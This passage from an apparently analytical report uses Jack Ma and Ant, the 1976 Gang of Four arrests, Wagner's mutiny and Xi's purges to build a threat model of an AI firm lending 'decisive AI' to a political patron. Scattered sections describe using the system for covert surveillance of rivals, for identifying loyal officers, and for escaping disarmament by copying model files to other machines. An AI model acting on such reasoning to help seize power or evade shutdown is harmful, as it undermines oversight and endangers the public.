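After the suspension, Ma disappeared from public view for about three months. As of April 2021, he could not leave China until Ant completed its restructuring, according to China Economic Review's *Ant IPO-approval process under investigation*. That month he called an old friend and business partner in France on behalf of the investigators.

The friend, a Singaporean businessman born in China, appears in the published accounts only as H. French police had arrested him at Bordeaux airport a few weeks earlier because of an Interpol red notice, an alert that asks police abroad to find a suspect. Prosecutors in the southern city of Dongguan had accused H of laundering money from a failed lending company. But the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists found from French court records that the Chinese authorities actually wanted him to testify against Sun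 Lijun. Sun, a former vice minister of public security, was later convicted of bribery and other crimes.

H's known connection with Sun was a business deal. H's lawyers said Sun asked him in 2018 to invest about $5 million in a security company in Hong Kong. H told a friend he had felt unable to refuse.

Ma told H that senior discipline commission officials had approached him. "They said I'm the only one who can persuade you to return," he said. He warned that the authorities would "definitely destroy" H if he stayed away. In further extracts in The Guardian's *Alibaba co-founder Jack Ma implicated in intimidation campaign by Chinese regime* (2025), Ma tells H that the officials are "doing this all for Sun, not for you", and asks, "Why did you involve me in this?" Ma later called H's lawyer to repeat the message.

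Two other friends and three security officials also called H. One of the officials, Wei Fujie, was a deputy director of the discipline commission's unit on the Sun case. He promised that H would face no prosecution, that China would withdraw the red notice and that H would get his bank accounts back. Meanwhile the police in China arrested H's sister. H stayed in France, where a court refused in July 2021 to extradite him, and the Chinese authorities convicted Sun without his help.

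H recorded the calls himself, and his lawyers used the transcripts to argue that the case against him was political, so they had an interest in what the court heard. Ma's representatives have questioned whether he was the caller. The lawyers replied that H had known Ma for years and had no doubt it was him, and that nobody had disputed the callers' identities during the French proceedings. The calls are consistent with one another, and the account is probably accurate.

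The Party centre could therefore use a weakened founder against an official, even though the founder had no known part in the official's crimes. Xu Ming had testified against a patron he had paid for years, whereas investigators wanted Ma only for his friendship with a possible witness. Ma complied, though he was plainly unhappy about it. The transcripts do not show that anyone promised him better treatment for Ant in return, and officials may not have needed to. An AI founder in the same position could give investigators far more than a telephone call, including the system itself and a record of everything a patron had asked it to do.

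### What Ant's supporters could not do

Ma had prepared for trouble with regulators by offering shares to the state. Its pension fund, its sovereign wealth fund, large state insurers and a company controlled by the state broadcaster became shareholders. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that these investors had helped Ant's application pass quickly through the securities regulators. Gary Rieschel, an American investor, said that Ma was politically savvy, but that this would not have mattered "if he hadn't made them all rich".

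By April 2021 the central government was investigating the sale's quick approval, including the regulators who had granted it, the local officials who had promoted the sale and the state companies that would have profited, according to Deccan Herald's *China investigates Ant Group's IPO approval process*. Bloomberg's own sources described a similar inquiry by several agencies, which also asked whether Ant had disclosed enough, according to The Star's *China probes Ant's speedy listing process after halting IPO* (2021).

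Ant may also have had a patron in its home city, Hangzhou, where Zhou Jiangyong was Party secretary. In 2019 an Ant subsidiary paid about 3 million yuan for stakes in two small payment companies owned by Zhou's younger brother. The Irish Times' *Jack Ma's Ant Group implicated in corruption scandal by Chinese state media* reports that the subsidiary later bought two plots of land in Hangzhou at a discount, winning one auction as the only qualified bidder. The brother said in a documentary the discipline commission made for state television that he had charged investors a high price because they wanted to take advantage of him.

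The discipline commission began investigating Zhou in August 2021, and the Party expelled him the following January. His was the first corruption case in which the commission cited "disorderly capital", the Taipei Times (2022) reported. Soon after the broadcast, an official statement demanded "no mercy" for "political gangs, small circles and vested interests" in the Party, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *China warns of no mercy in regulatory crackdown* (2022).

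The evidence against Ant is incomplete. The documentary did not name it, and The China Project's *Life in prison for ex-Hangzhou Party boss Zhou Jiangyong* notes that prosecutors did not name any financial technology company. Even if Zhou favoured Ant, a city Party secretary could help with land and subsidies but could do nothing about the central bank.

The political families had even less to offer in a crisis. Jiang Zemin and Jia Qinglin had retired, and their relatives held small stakes that paid off only if Ant did well. There is no public evidence that either family tried to save the sale or used Ant against Xi. They were not bound to Ant the way Guo and Ma Jian were bound to each other, since each of those two could send the other to prison. Shareholders who have not broken the law lose money when a company falls out of favour, and they have good reason to keep quiet about it.

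The Party centre acted before outsiders could see an alliance between Ant and a faction, and perhaps before one existed. An AI firm that hopes well-connected shareholders will protect it may find that their names are enough to attract an investigation. State bodies were divided before Xi decided to block the sale. State funds invested in Ant and securities officials sped up the sale, while the central bank worried about it. After his decision, no agency or shareholder is known to have resisted openly.

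But the share sale was also unusually easy for the centre to stop, since the exchange could do it with a one-page letter. Boyu had held its stake since 2016 without any known objection. The sale forced a decision because it had a fixed date, a published list of shareholders and a need for official approval. A private AI company can train a model and let a politician use it without selling shares to the public, so the centre might get neither a list of owners nor a deadline.

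## Two struggles settled by armed units: Beijing in 1976 and Wagner in 2023

Xu Ming, Guo Wengui and Jack Ma commanded nobody who could have resisted an arrest. Like most businesspeople known to have worked with Chinese officials, they dealt in money and favours. Decisive AI would be worth more to a patron and would be closer to having soldiers, so it is useful to compare two struggles in which one side had them. In October 1976 a few Chinese leaders used the unit that guarded them to arrest four colleagues. In June 2023 the Wagner Group, a Russian private military company, sent an armed column towards Moscow, which turned back within a day.

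### The arrest of the Gang of Four

Mao Zedong died on 9 September 1976, at the end of the Cultural Revolution, the campaign against supposed enemies inside the Party that he had begun ten years earlier. He left the leadership to Hua Guofeng, the premier and first vice chairman of the Party. Hua's rivals, later known as the Gang of Four, were Mao's widow, Jiang Qing; the propaganda chief, Yao Wenyuan; and two Shanghai politicians, Zhang Chunqiao and Wang Hongwen. All four had risen through the Cultural Revolution.

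The Gang held powerful posts. Zhang and Wang were two of the four remaining members of the Standing Committee; the others were Hua and Marshal Ye Jianying, the 79-year-old defence minister. Zhang also headed the army's political department. The Gang controlled the main newspapers, and its allies ran Shanghai, which had a large militia. But few officers respected the four, who had contributed little to the Communist victory of 1949. "I have no iron in my hand, just a pen," Yao wrote in his diary that February.

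Hua could probably have won a vote in the Politburo. Torigian (2022), in *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion*, counts at least six members on Hua's side against the Gang's four. But the Gang could then have appealed to the Central Committee, where it had many supporters. Ye and Chen Yun, another Party elder, went through the membership list several times and decided that a vote there was too risky.

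In late September, two of Hua's allies also discussed a Soviet precedent while weighing whether to hold a meeting or make arrests. In 1957 most of the Presidium, the Soviet equivalent of the Politburo, tried to remove Nikita Khrushchev. His defence minister flew Central Committee members to Moscow in military planes, and they kept him in office.

Hua chose arrests. Scharping (2001), in *Chinas Militär in der Kulturrevolution*, pieces together the evening of 6 October from Chinese biographies and memoirs. Hua called a Standing Committee meeting in Zhongnanhai, the leadership's walled compound in Beijing, supposedly to discuss Mao's legacy and a mausoleum. He and Ye sat facing the door on two sofas, the only furniture left in the room. Wang Dongxing, Mao's former bodyguard, waited behind a screen with some of the guards he now commanded.

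Zhang Chunqiao came in first. Hua read him a short arrest order, and the guards led him away. The same thing happened to Wang Hongwen. Yao was not on the Standing Committee, so the guards arrested him at the entrance instead of bringing him before Hua and Ye. Others arrested Jiang Qing at her home nearby. The Politburo met that night, when the Gang could no longer take part, and made Hua chairman of the Party.

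Scharping finds that about ten people knew the operational plan and that another 29 helped or supported it to some degree. Ten of the 19 full and alternate members of the Politburo knew at least something about it. Many people therefore shared the secret, although most of them did not know the date or the method. Ye moved between several houses to make himself harder to watch and played Peking opera loudly to cover his conversations.

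The army took no part in the arrests, but Ye had prepared it to act if they went wrong. The day before the arrests, he told the acting chief of staff to stay by the telephone and keep control of the services. Torigian doubts that Hua would have dared to go ahead without this support.

### How the press and Shanghai changed hands

The winners had little trouble with the Gang's newspapers. *How the Guangming Daily Was Taken Over* (Sun and Sun, 2010) records the memories of Sun Zhongfan, an official in the Party's personnel department. On 7 October his superior told him to come to Zhongnanhai and bring his toiletries. He expected to be locked up, because Wang Hongwen had criticised him by name. Instead, a Politburo member showed him a note in Hua's handwriting that put him and two others in charge of the Guangming Daily, a newspaper for intellectuals.

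The editor, Mo Ai, read the note and said he obeyed. Two of the new supervisors then rode to the office in his car. They did not tell the staff that the Gang had fallen, but they read the proofs every night and removed its propaganda. By the fifth day, the editors were sending them pages that contained none. Sun told this story more than thirty years later and had been on the winning side, but he had little reason to invent the details of the routine.

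The leaders of Shanghai were harder to convince. Hua's side showed some of them its evidence in Beijing on 7 October, and one, Ma Tianshui, complained that the evidence was thin and that this was a palace coup. Others wanted to fight, and one proposed shutting the port and holding out for years. But on 13 October Ma told them that "the militia simply cannot resist the military", and they gave in.

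So the guards had to seize only four people. The editors and the militia's commanders could still have resisted, but they would have been defying the Party's legal head on behalf of leaders who had disappeared. An AI company's employees might be in a similar position if a new leadership sent them a signed order. They would have to decide quickly whether to obey it, probably without knowing who had won.

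### What decided the struggle

Torigian compares two explanations of how leaders win power in Communist states, using the arrests and three other struggles that followed the deaths of Stalin and Mao. In what he calls the economic model, leaders compete for the support of a defined group by offering better rewards or policies, and the army and police enforce whatever the group decides. The model resembles the theory of the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith, who hold that paying supporters is the essence of ruling.

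Torigian's own explanation, the authority model, starts from the weakness of the rules. Nobody neutral enforces them, and they often leave open which body has the right to decide. He draws three conclusions:

1. Personal prestige and compromising material count for more than policies or rewards.
2. Contenders fight over which body will make the decision, because different bodies would decide differently.
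3. The army and the police can choose which orders to obey, so control of them matters even when they don't fire a shot.

The Gang's fall fits the second and third points very well. The plotters kept the decision away from the Central Committee and relied on guards, with the army in reserve. But votes still mattered. Hua's allies counted them carefully, and chose force partly because they might lose a vote.

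Zhang knew he had little military prestige. When he joined the Standing Committee in 1973, he asked his daughter which military unit he had ever created and which campaign he had ever fought. Senior officers still followed Ye, even though Mao had taken the army's daily business away from him in February 1976 on the grounds that he was ill.

Zhang also feared what was in the files. His wife had written propaganda for the Japanese after they captured and tortured her in 1943, and he jailed two people who found out. When Jiang complained that the security ministry kept an archive on her, he sent a thousand people to search its collection. Neither of them could destroy everything, but it is unclear whether the files brought them down. Hua's side mainly used Mao's recorded criticisms of the Gang, which were rather mild. Mao had said the problem was not a big one and could wait for years.

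Torigian thinks most accounts, which treat the arrests as a victory of moderates over radicals, exaggerate the differences over policy, since the Gang had few ideas independent of Mao's. After the arrests, Hua's government kept praising the Cultural Revolution and told propaganda workers to call the Gang extreme rightists. But Torigian also writes that Hua wanted rapid economic growth and almost certainly expected the Gang to get in the way. Policy may therefore have affected when Hua acted, even if it did not decide who won.

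Scholars also disagree about who deserves the credit. Scharping calls Ye the main strategist and says he built the coalition from men he had known since the 1920s and 1930s, ties that mattered more than formal posts. In Scharping's account, Hua joined only gradually, once Ye had promised to support him as chairman. Torigian emphasises Hua's position as acting head of the Party, and reports Hua's claim that he was the first to suggest the arrests. Hua and Ye both had reasons to exaggerate their roles. The plot probably needed Hua's office, Ye's prestige and Wang Dongxing's guards.

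*"Smashing the Gang of Four" Revisited* reverses the official charge of usurpation, arguing that Hua's faction took power by military force while Jiang's tried to win it through legitimate procedures. Torigian agrees that the Gang was not planning a coup, but thinks it expected to share power under Hua. Scharping, however, repeats a claim from the Chinese literature that Mao's nephew ordered a tank division into Beijing and that Ye cancelled the order. This claim is weak evidence of a plot because the winners needed such a story.

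In a review, Shih calls Torigian's *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion* a major contribution, although it relies on documents and memoirs and Shih has argued for studying factions through systematic data on officials' careers. All four of the book's cases come from the years after a dictator's death, when nobody had fully replaced his authority, so they are less informative about a faction that moves against a leader who is still in control.

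Torigian also finds limits on the use of force. Contenders in Communist states try to look legitimate, losers nearly always stay in the Party, and soldiers or secret police do not overthrow a united civilian leadership. If he is right, an outsider with a powerful weapon would need someone inside the leadership to make its use look legal.

### Wagner's march on Moscow

Yevgeny Prigozhin was such an outsider. He was a St Petersburg businessman with large state catering contracts, and he co-founded Wagner in 2014. The company fought for Russian interests in Ukraine, Syria and several African countries. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine stalled in 2022, the authorities let Prigozhin recruit tens of thousands of convicts. By May 2023 his men had taken the city of Bakhmut, Russia's main gain in months.

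Wagner was private mostly in name. Vladimir Putin said after the mutiny that the state had paid it about 86 billion roubles, roughly a billion dollars, in one year. The Defence Ministry supplied its ammunition, and Prigozhin publicly accused the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, and the chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, of withholding it.

On 10 June 2023 the ministry ordered all volunteer units to sign contracts with it by 1 July, which would have ended Prigozhin's control of his army. He refused, and on 13 June Putin backed the ministry. On 23 June Prigozhin said Russian forces had bombed one of his camps, which the ministry denied. He then announced a "march for justice" to remove the military leadership.

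The next morning his men took over the army headquarters in Rostov-on-Don without a battle. Russia was running much of the war from there. Another column drove north along the motorway to Moscow. It shot down a command aircraft and at least one helicopter, and killed at least 13 servicemen. Prigozhin claimed to have 25,000 men; some estimates put the number at 8,000. By evening, he said, the column was within 200 kilometres of the capital. Then he accepted a deal brokered by Alexander Lukashenko, the president of Belarus. The state would drop the charges and Prigozhin would leave for Belarus. Fighters who had not joined the march could sign up with the ministry.

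### Why it got so far, and why nobody joined

Russia had sent most of its combat troops to Ukraine, so little between Rostov and Moscow could stop armoured vehicles. The National Guard, which is responsible for order inside the country, had no tanks, and its commander asked for some after the mutiny. Wagner's fighters were experienced, and the state had given them heavy weapons.

Uncertainty probably helped Prigozhin as well. For months Putin had let him insult the minister and the generals in ways that would have put most Russians in prison. Prigozhin said he was acting against them, not the president. An officer at a roadblock could not be sure how Putin would see the march, and might reasonably have preferred to let the column pass. The officials whom Ma Jian's officers pressed had been in a similar position.

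Putin removed that uncertainty on the morning of 24 June, when he called the march treason in a televised address. From then on, an officer who joined would have been rebelling against the president to help a businessman keep his company. Prigozhin had no candidate to replace Putin and no office from which to give orders. He had publicly humiliated much of the high command, and his men were now killing Russian pilots. Even officers who agreed with him about Shoigu had good reason to wait for others to join first, and if they all waited, nobody would join.

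Wagner did have friends in the army. Mikhail Mizintsev, a former deputy defence minister, had joined the company that spring. General Sergei Surovikin, who commanded Russia's aerospace forces, had been its link with the ministry, and Prigozhin often praised him. American officials told reporters that Surovikin had known about the plan in advance, a claim the Kremlin dismissed as speculation. But on the first night Surovikin recorded a video urging the fighters to stop and obey Putin.

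The head of the National Guard also said that the plan had leaked, and that the authorities had learned from people around Prigozhin that a rebellion would begin between 22 and 25 June. If so, they were surprisingly badly prepared. The Guard's head may have wanted to make his own side look better informed than it was.

Surovikin then disappeared from public view. On 23 August Russian state media reported that he had lost his command, and in September he reappeared on an official visit to Algeria. The authorities have not publicly charged him.

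Prigozhin and other Wagner commanders met Putin in the Kremlin five days after the march, and Prigozhin travelled freely for a while. On 23 August, two months after the mutiny began, his private plane crashed north-west of Moscow, killing all ten people on board, including Prigozhin and Wagner's other founder, Dmitry Utkin. American officials suspected an explosion on the plane. The Kremlin denied killing Prigozhin, and no independent investigation has established the cause.

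The state dismantled the company more slowly. In July 2023 the ministry said it had collected more than 2,000 pieces of Wagner's equipment, including tanks. Some of the fighters joined the National Guard, and a new force under the ministry gradually took over the work in Africa. One estimate puts Wagner's strength at 85,000 in 2023 and 5,000 a year later. Shoigu, whom Prigozhin had wanted to remove, stayed in his post until May 2024.

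### Office and force compared

| | Beijing, 1976 | Wagner, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Official position | Acting head of the Party, defence minister, commander of the guards | None |
| Armed force used | The leadership's own guards, with the army in reserve | A column of thousands of fighters |
| People who had to know | About 40, most of them only in part | Thousands, once the march began |
| Access to the targets | Invited them to a meeting | Had to drive to Moscow |
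| Supreme leader | Dead for four weeks | Alive, and able to denounce the march |
| Outcome | The Gang's allies gave in within about a week | The column turned back within a day |

Hua's group used far fewer armed men than Prigozhin, but it could decide where its opponents would be on a particular evening. It could also ask the Politburo to approve the arrests that same night. Even if Prigozhin had reached Moscow, he might not have known whom to arrest next or who would obey him afterwards.

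The last two rows make it hard to say how much of the difference came from holding office. Ye was careful not to move while Mao lived. According to Scharping, when asked about the Gang that spring, Ye pointed his thumb up and then down, meaning Mao had to go to heaven before the Gang could go to hell. If Hua's group had tried the same arrests a year earlier, Mao could have ended the attempt with a single statement, much as Putin did on television. A faction inside the Chinese leadership would face the same obstacle while Xi is healthy and can reach the army.

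The two cases also differ in how much warning the weaker side had. The Gang went to a meeting suspecting nothing, while the ministry gave Prigozhin three weeks' notice that he would lose his army, and he used the time to start a mutiny. If the Party centre publicly set a date for taking over an AI company, the founder and any patron he had might have a similar reason to act first. The centre would be safer arriving unannounced, as Hua's representatives did at the Guangming Daily.

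### What a software firm would lack

Wagner could occupy a headquarters by itself. An AI firm would have computers and engineers but no troops, so unless its system could replace armed supporters, it would need a patron with guards or police to arrest anyone. It would therefore depend even more than Prigozhin did on a faction committing to its side. The commander of a guard unit would be more useful to it than a sympathetic general with troops a thousand kilometres away.

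The firm would also be easier to stop than Wagner in one respect. Wagner's vehicles carried enough fuel and ammunition for a day's march, so the state had to fight them or negotiate. The Party centre could cut the power to a data centre without sending soldiers, if it knew which building to disconnect.

But that knowledge would be harder to get than it was in 2023, when Russians could follow Wagner's column on their phones. A patron could use an AI system for weeks to read his rivals' messages or work out which officers would support him, and an outside observer would see only a busy data centre. Used like this, the firm would be working in secret, as Ye did, rather than in the open like Prigozhin. If the Gang had had the same system, it might have flagged that Ye kept changing houses and that so many generals were visiting him.

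The firm would also be harder to disarm afterwards than Wagner was. Russia's defence ministry could count the tanks that Wagner handed over. Anyone with a copy of a model's files could run it on other suitable machines, so seizing the firm's servers would not prove that the model was gone.

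## Sun Lijun, Zhang Youxia and Chen Jining: factions under Xi Jinping, 2020–2026

A firm with decisive AI but no soldiers would need a partner inside the leadership, and Xi Jinping has removed many possible partners. Police vice-minister Sun Lijun, General Zhang Youxia and Shanghai Party secretary Chen Jining all reached their highest posts under Xi, so their cases are better evidence about the present than those of Bo Xilai and Zhou Yongkang, who became powerful before he took office. The investigation of Chen, which began on 24 November 2026, has already affected two AI companies.

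### Sun Lijun and the police

Sun became a vice minister of public security in March 2018, before he was 50. Guoguang Wu attributes Sun's rise to his closeness to Meng Jianzhu, who had replaced Zhou as head of the political and legal commission. Xi's leadership evidently approved of Sun's work, which included clearing out Zhou's followers. In April 2020 the authorities announced that they were investigating Sun. By the end of October they were also investigating the police chiefs of Chongqing and Shanghai and a former police chief of Jiangsu. All three had risen in Meng's time and were reportedly close to Meng.

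The discipline commission published its accusations after 17 months. It said Sun had "hugely inflated political ambitions", had formed gangs and factions and had seized control of key departments, according to Zheng's *‘Decadent’ former Chinese police chief Sun Lijun to face trial for corruption*. It also accused him of secretly keeping a large amount of confidential material.

In September 2022, weeks before a Party congress, a court in Changchun gave Sun a suspended death sentence that could become life in prison without parole. He had pleaded guilty to taking 646 million yuan in bribes, helping criminals evade justice, manipulating the securities market and illegally possessing firearms, as Zheng reported in *Chinese ‘political clique’ leader Sun Lijun faces life in jail for corruption*. That same week, courts jailed five former police chiefs linked to his case.

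Sun's bribes came to about five times what the court found Zhou and his family had accepted, though Zhou ranked far above Sun. Some of the money was for government jobs and promotions. This makes the charge that Sun built a faction more believable, because officials who had paid him for their posts had a reason to keep him in office.

The faction's purpose is much less clear. The reported accusations do not specify which departments Sun seized, what the confidential papers were or what he meant to do with either. Wu recorded rumours that Sun's fall was connected with misconduct during the pandemic and that Xi would go after Meng next, but thought it too early to say whether Meng was a target. Investigators wanted evidence badly enough to have Jack Ma telephone a possible witness in France. Sun may have kept the papers as part of a plot, or to bargain with if his colleagues turned on him.

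### Zhang Youxia and the army

Zhou's fall did not show how much harder it is to remove a patron who still holds his post. Zhang was a serving vice chairman of the Central Military Commission and a Politburo member when he fell in January 2026, together with Liu Zhenli, chief of staff of the commission's Joint Staff Department. AP's *China expels 2 top military leaders accused of corruption* (2026) ranks Zhang second only to Xi in the military, and The Straits Times' *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption* (2026) calls him a close ally of Xi.

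The Politburo approved the expulsion of both men from the Party on 21 September. Investigators had found that they formed "self-serving cliques", were disloyal and dishonest to the Party, and took huge bribes for helping others win promotion, according to Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026). Military prosecutors would take over the case. Xi had said in March that no one in the armed forces may harbour disloyalty to the Party.

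The charge of forming cliques was new at most for serving generals of this rank, although Ruberry (2026), in *Xi purges top generals for 'disloyalty'*, quoted a description of it as "unprecedented". The discipline commission had accused Sun of nearly the same thing in 2021, and in 2016 Xi had alleged political conspiracy by two retired vice chairmen of Zhang's commission.

The announcement did not say who belonged to the cliques or what the two generals had done that was disloyal. Analysts cited in Hürriyet Daily News' *China ruling party says ‘eliminated dangers’ after 33 expelled* (2026) think Xi is using the purges to clear the way to extend his rule. That might explain the timing, but not why he picked Zhang. Xi may have feared a general with a following of his own, found that Zhang was selling promotions, or both. A trial may not settle the question, because a military court can easily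 keep the evidence secret.

Zhang's case is discouraging for a firm seeking armed protection. Senior officers still followed Marshal Ye Jianying in 1976, after Mao had sidelined him. Zhang held the highest formal position in the army after Xi, but there is no public sign that any unit acted on his behalf. Officers might have obeyed him if he had asked, but he may never have had the chance or the wish to ask.

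### The October plenum

The Central Committee met from 26 to 29 October 2026 and confirmed the expulsion of 33 people from the Party, a record according to Hürriyet Daily News. The Chinese text of the communique names all 33. The Central Military Commission had investigated 16 of them and the discipline commission 17. Another official, Li Yunze, lost his Party posts but remained a member. Kommersant's *На пленуме ЦК КПК из партии исключили 33 высокопоставленных чиновника* (2026) cites NBC News as calling this the biggest purge since Mao, and relays reports that a record number of members missed the meeting.

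Several of the 33 had held posts that would interest a technology firm. Jin Zhuanglong had led the industry ministry, which helps oversee telecoms and computing power. Zhong Shaojun had been a personal aide to Xi since Xi's years in Zhejiang, and later ran the general office of the Central Military Commission. Zhong's expulsion suggests that even those closest to Xi cannot count on keeping his trust.

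To fill the gaps, the committee promoted ten alternates to full membership. It also added General Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo. He had spent years running the army's discipline inspection, investigating other officers.

The communique also called for special attention to Party organisations in "emerging fields", a phrase that usually covers new kinds of private business and their workers. It did not mention AI companies, but more active Party branches inside them would give the Party centre more people who might notice unusual projects or visitors.

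The leadership said it had removed "serious dangers hidden within the Party, the state, and the military", in Xinhua's English version. It also set the next Party congress for the second half of 2027. Loo (2026) notes in *China's Communist Party pledges tighter discipline ahead of 2027 congress* that Xi is widely expected to seek a fourth term as Party leader there. Less than four weeks after the meeting, the Party announced that it was investigating another Politburo member.

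### Chen Jining and two AI companies

Xinhua's *Shanghai Party chief Chen Jining under investigation* (2026), the official statement on Chen, lists his posts and says the discipline commission suspects him of severe violations of discipline and laws, but gives no details. The Straits Times' *China investigates Politburo member Chen Jining, state media reports* (2026) says he is the fourth Politburo member put under investigation since 2025, after He Weidong, Ma Xingrui and Zhang. The Politburo had 24 members when its term began in 2022, so Xi has now turned against a sixth of them.

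Chen, who is 62, is an environmental scientist with a doctorate from Imperial College London. He became president of Tsinghua University, then environment minister, mayor of Beijing and, in 2022, Party secretary of Shanghai. The Shanghai post has often led to the Standing Committee. Xi held it briefly in 2007, and Premier Li Qiang held it later.

*China's purgemeister Xi Jinping strikes again* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) places Chen Jining in a political network that grew up at Tsinghua University. Tatlow and Feng identify its leader as Chen Xi, a former Party secretary of the university who later ran the department in charge of the Party's senior appointments. Chen Xi retired in the summer of 2026, and they suggest that Chen Jining may have lost his protector. But Xi Jinping also took his doctorate at Tsinghua, knew Chen Xi well and promoted Chen Jining, so the network grew with his help. Nobody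 has publicly doubted Chen Jining's loyalty to the Party.

Intelligence Online's *Chen Jining, première victime d'une nouvelle vague de purges* (2026) presents Chen as the first victim of a new wave of purges that starts with the "Tsinghua clique". It reports that the investigation did not surprise the best-informed circles in Beijing, a claim that is easier to make after the event. Bishop's *Another Politburo member goes down* (2026), written on the day of the announcement, calls it a surprise and reports that recent rumours had named the Party secretary of Chongqing instead. Bishop adds, "We have no idea what got him in trouble."

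The Chinese political scientist Mao Shoulong offered an explanation that did not depend on anything Chen had done. He argued that where power has no outside checks, an official's intellect, reputation or record cannot guarantee self-restraint. The platform Weixin deleted his article, according to Cowhig (2026), who translated it. Mao's argument does little to explain why Xi chose Chen at this moment, since it would apply equally well to Chen's colleagues.

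Chen's fall affected two AI companies he had championed. StepFun, which develops AI models, and Infinigence, which supplies computing power to AI developers, stopped preparing to list their shares in Hong Kong shortly after the announcement, two people told Reuters (summarised in Faisal, 2026, *Chinese AI Firms Halt Hong Kong IPO Plans*). The investigation has put state-backed technology investments under scrutiny.

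This is the clearest documented link so far between a fallen Politburo member and Chinese AI firms, but it is limited. Supporting local companies is part of a Shanghai Party secretary's job, and there is no public evidence that Chen took money from either firm, shielded it from regulators or asked it for political help. The link also comes from his work in Shanghai rather than from Tsinghua. Tsinghua is important to Chinese AI research, but that is no reason to think its political network controls AI companies.

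Even this ordinary kind of support became a liability within days. Analysts told Reuters that relationships with powerful officials can help decide which Chinese AI companies attract investment and go public. A founder therefore has commercial reasons to seek a patron, regardless of either person's politics, and may be unable to end the association when the patron falls.

### Is there still a faction to join?

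The three cases strongly support the view that Xi has broken up every base of power that does not depend on him. If so, no patron could protect a firm for long. Sun had followers in the police, Zhang's base was the army and Chen's was China's richest city, yet none of them is known to have delayed his own removal.

Victor Shih's *Coalitions of the Weak* (2022) explains why a leader might want subordinates who cannot protect anyone. Shih argues that Mao, in his later years, replaced experienced, well-connected officials with people who could not threaten him. Some had a stain on their record, such as veterans of an army whose leader had broken with Mao in the 1930s. Others, including the Gang of Four's propagandists, had little experience and few friends among the generals. According to Shih, later leaders also passed power to weak successors, which is why Xi could take control so quickly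 after 2012.

Chen spent 17 years at a university before he entered government, so he somewhat resembles one of Shih's weak subordinates. Zhang, a career general, does not, and removing him brought Xi closer to the arrangement Shih describes. But Mao's coalition held together only while he was alive, and four weeks after his death one part of it arrested another. A weak official might also want decisive AI more than a strong one would, because the AI could do some of the work of the followers he lacks.

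Guoguang Wu interprets the police purges differently. He divides them into three waves. The first removed Zhou and his loyal followers. The second, which began in 2018, removed people who had deserted Zhou for Xi, as well as Meng Hongwei, a vice minister who was also president of Interpol at the time. The third, from 2020, removed Sun and others in Meng Jianzhu's circle. In each wave, officials with closer ties to Xi replaced those with weaker ones.

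In October 2020 the discipline commission also began investigating an official outside the police, Dong Hong, who had worked for Wang Qishan since the 1990s and had led inspection teams against Xi's enemies. Wang had run the anti-corruption campaign in Xi's first term. Wu concluded that former allies were becoming targets, and expected this to continue for as long as Xi stayed in power.

Wu's account also shows how quickly a new network can form. In 2020 the Ministry of Public Security had nine leaders, and each seemed to have a personal tie to Xi or, for the more junior ones, to Wang Xiaohong, a policeman who had worked in the same city as Xi in Fujian. One official who had served under Wang ran the branch responsible for political security. As far as anyone could tell, the ministry's leaders were loyal to Xi, but some of them owed their careers to Wang first, so they would already have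 someone to follow if Xi were gone.

"Clique" is the accusers' word, and any official who has ever promoted people will have something that looks like one. That is a reason to doubt that Sun's or Zhang's supposed faction was a conspiracy, but it barely weakens Wu's argument, which needs only the fact that a leader cannot choose every police chief himself. He has to let trusted subordinates recommend people, and the people they recommend will be grateful to them.

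Constant purges may also encourage the kind of bargain they are meant to prevent, because an official who expects to fall whatever he does has less to lose from a dangerous ally. Xi seems to worry about this. In a 2026 speech he complained about officials who profess loyalty but "stand ready to jump ship at any moment", according to The Week's *Empty seats in the Great Hall* (2026). The magazine also quotes a Singaporean columnist, Han Yong Hong, who thinks Xi has struggled to win genuine loyalty despite his extraordinary power.

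Frightened officials would pay well for a warning. The false rumour about Chongqing's Party secretary suggests how poor their information can be, and The Straits Times has carried a report on an underground market for leaks about the purges. An AI system that could work out whom investigators would approach next would be very valuable to them, long before it could determine who ruled China.

But there is little direct evidence that officials respond to fear by making new alliances. Sun's hoard of confidential papers could be an example, but his reasons for keeping it are unknown. Frightened officials can also inform on somebody else, which is safer. If a founder with decisive AI approached a politician, the politician could report the founder to Xi the same evening and expect a reward. A politician who hesitated would have to worry that the founder had made the same offer to a colleague who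 would report it immediately.

An AI firm could therefore probably still find a patron, since Xi's own followers have clients and ambitions. But the protection would be much worse than what Guo Wengui enjoyed for about six years, because no official below Xi can now promise a firm that he will still be in office next year. It might be enough to get a project started or to keep an inspector away for a few months.

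### The unsettled succession

Xi is 73 and has named no successor. A fourth term would keep him in power until 2032. Yang (2026), in *Xi Jinping’s Succession Conundrum*, argues that he cannot safely choose an heir, because officials would start to cultivate the heir while Xi was still in charge. Mao destroyed two chosen successors, Liu Shaoqi and Lin Biao, and Deng Xiaoping later discarded two of his own. An eighteenth-century emperor tried to solve the problem by keeping his choice of heir secret until he died.

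Yang thinks Chen's good prospects may have been his greatest liability. Observers had been discussing him for some time, and in October 2025 the political scientist Daniel Mattingly called him a potential successor who might take over in 2032. Scholars quoted in SETN's *陳吉寧落馬！分析：影響21大人事布局 習近平不打算設接班人* (2026) also think his fall may mean Xi does not intend to have an heir. The theory fits the timing well, since Chen fell less than a year before a congress at which he could have expected promotion. But it would fit the fall of almost any rising politician, and nothing Xi or the discipline commission has published supports it directly.

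If Yang is right, the official who looks most useful to a firm may be the most dangerous to choose. A likely successor has money, a famous city and visitors who want to know him, and Xi watches him closely for the same reasons. A deputy whom nobody mentions as a future leader would attract less attention but could do less for the firm.

Open opposition to a fourth term for Xi has come from outside China. In November 2026 Xue Jian, who founded the Jiangsu Wenfeng Group, published a letter asking Xi to step aside in favor of a committee, according to Tatlow and Feng. Xue was living in Tokyo, beyond the reach of the Chinese police. An official inside China who agreed with him would have strong reason to say nothing until Xi fell ill or died.

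Wu predicted in 2020 that loyalists who had once worked with Xi against common enemies would fight one another to succeed him. They know one another's methods, and several have helped run purges. While Xi is healthy, they can only compete for his favour, and a hidden AI system is a risky way to win it. If he suddenly became unable to govern, nobody would have a clear right to replace him, and the contenders might argue over which body should decide, as Hua Guofeng's allies did in 1976. A patron would then need to protect the firm only until the first arrests.

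## DeepSeek's owners and protectors in 2026

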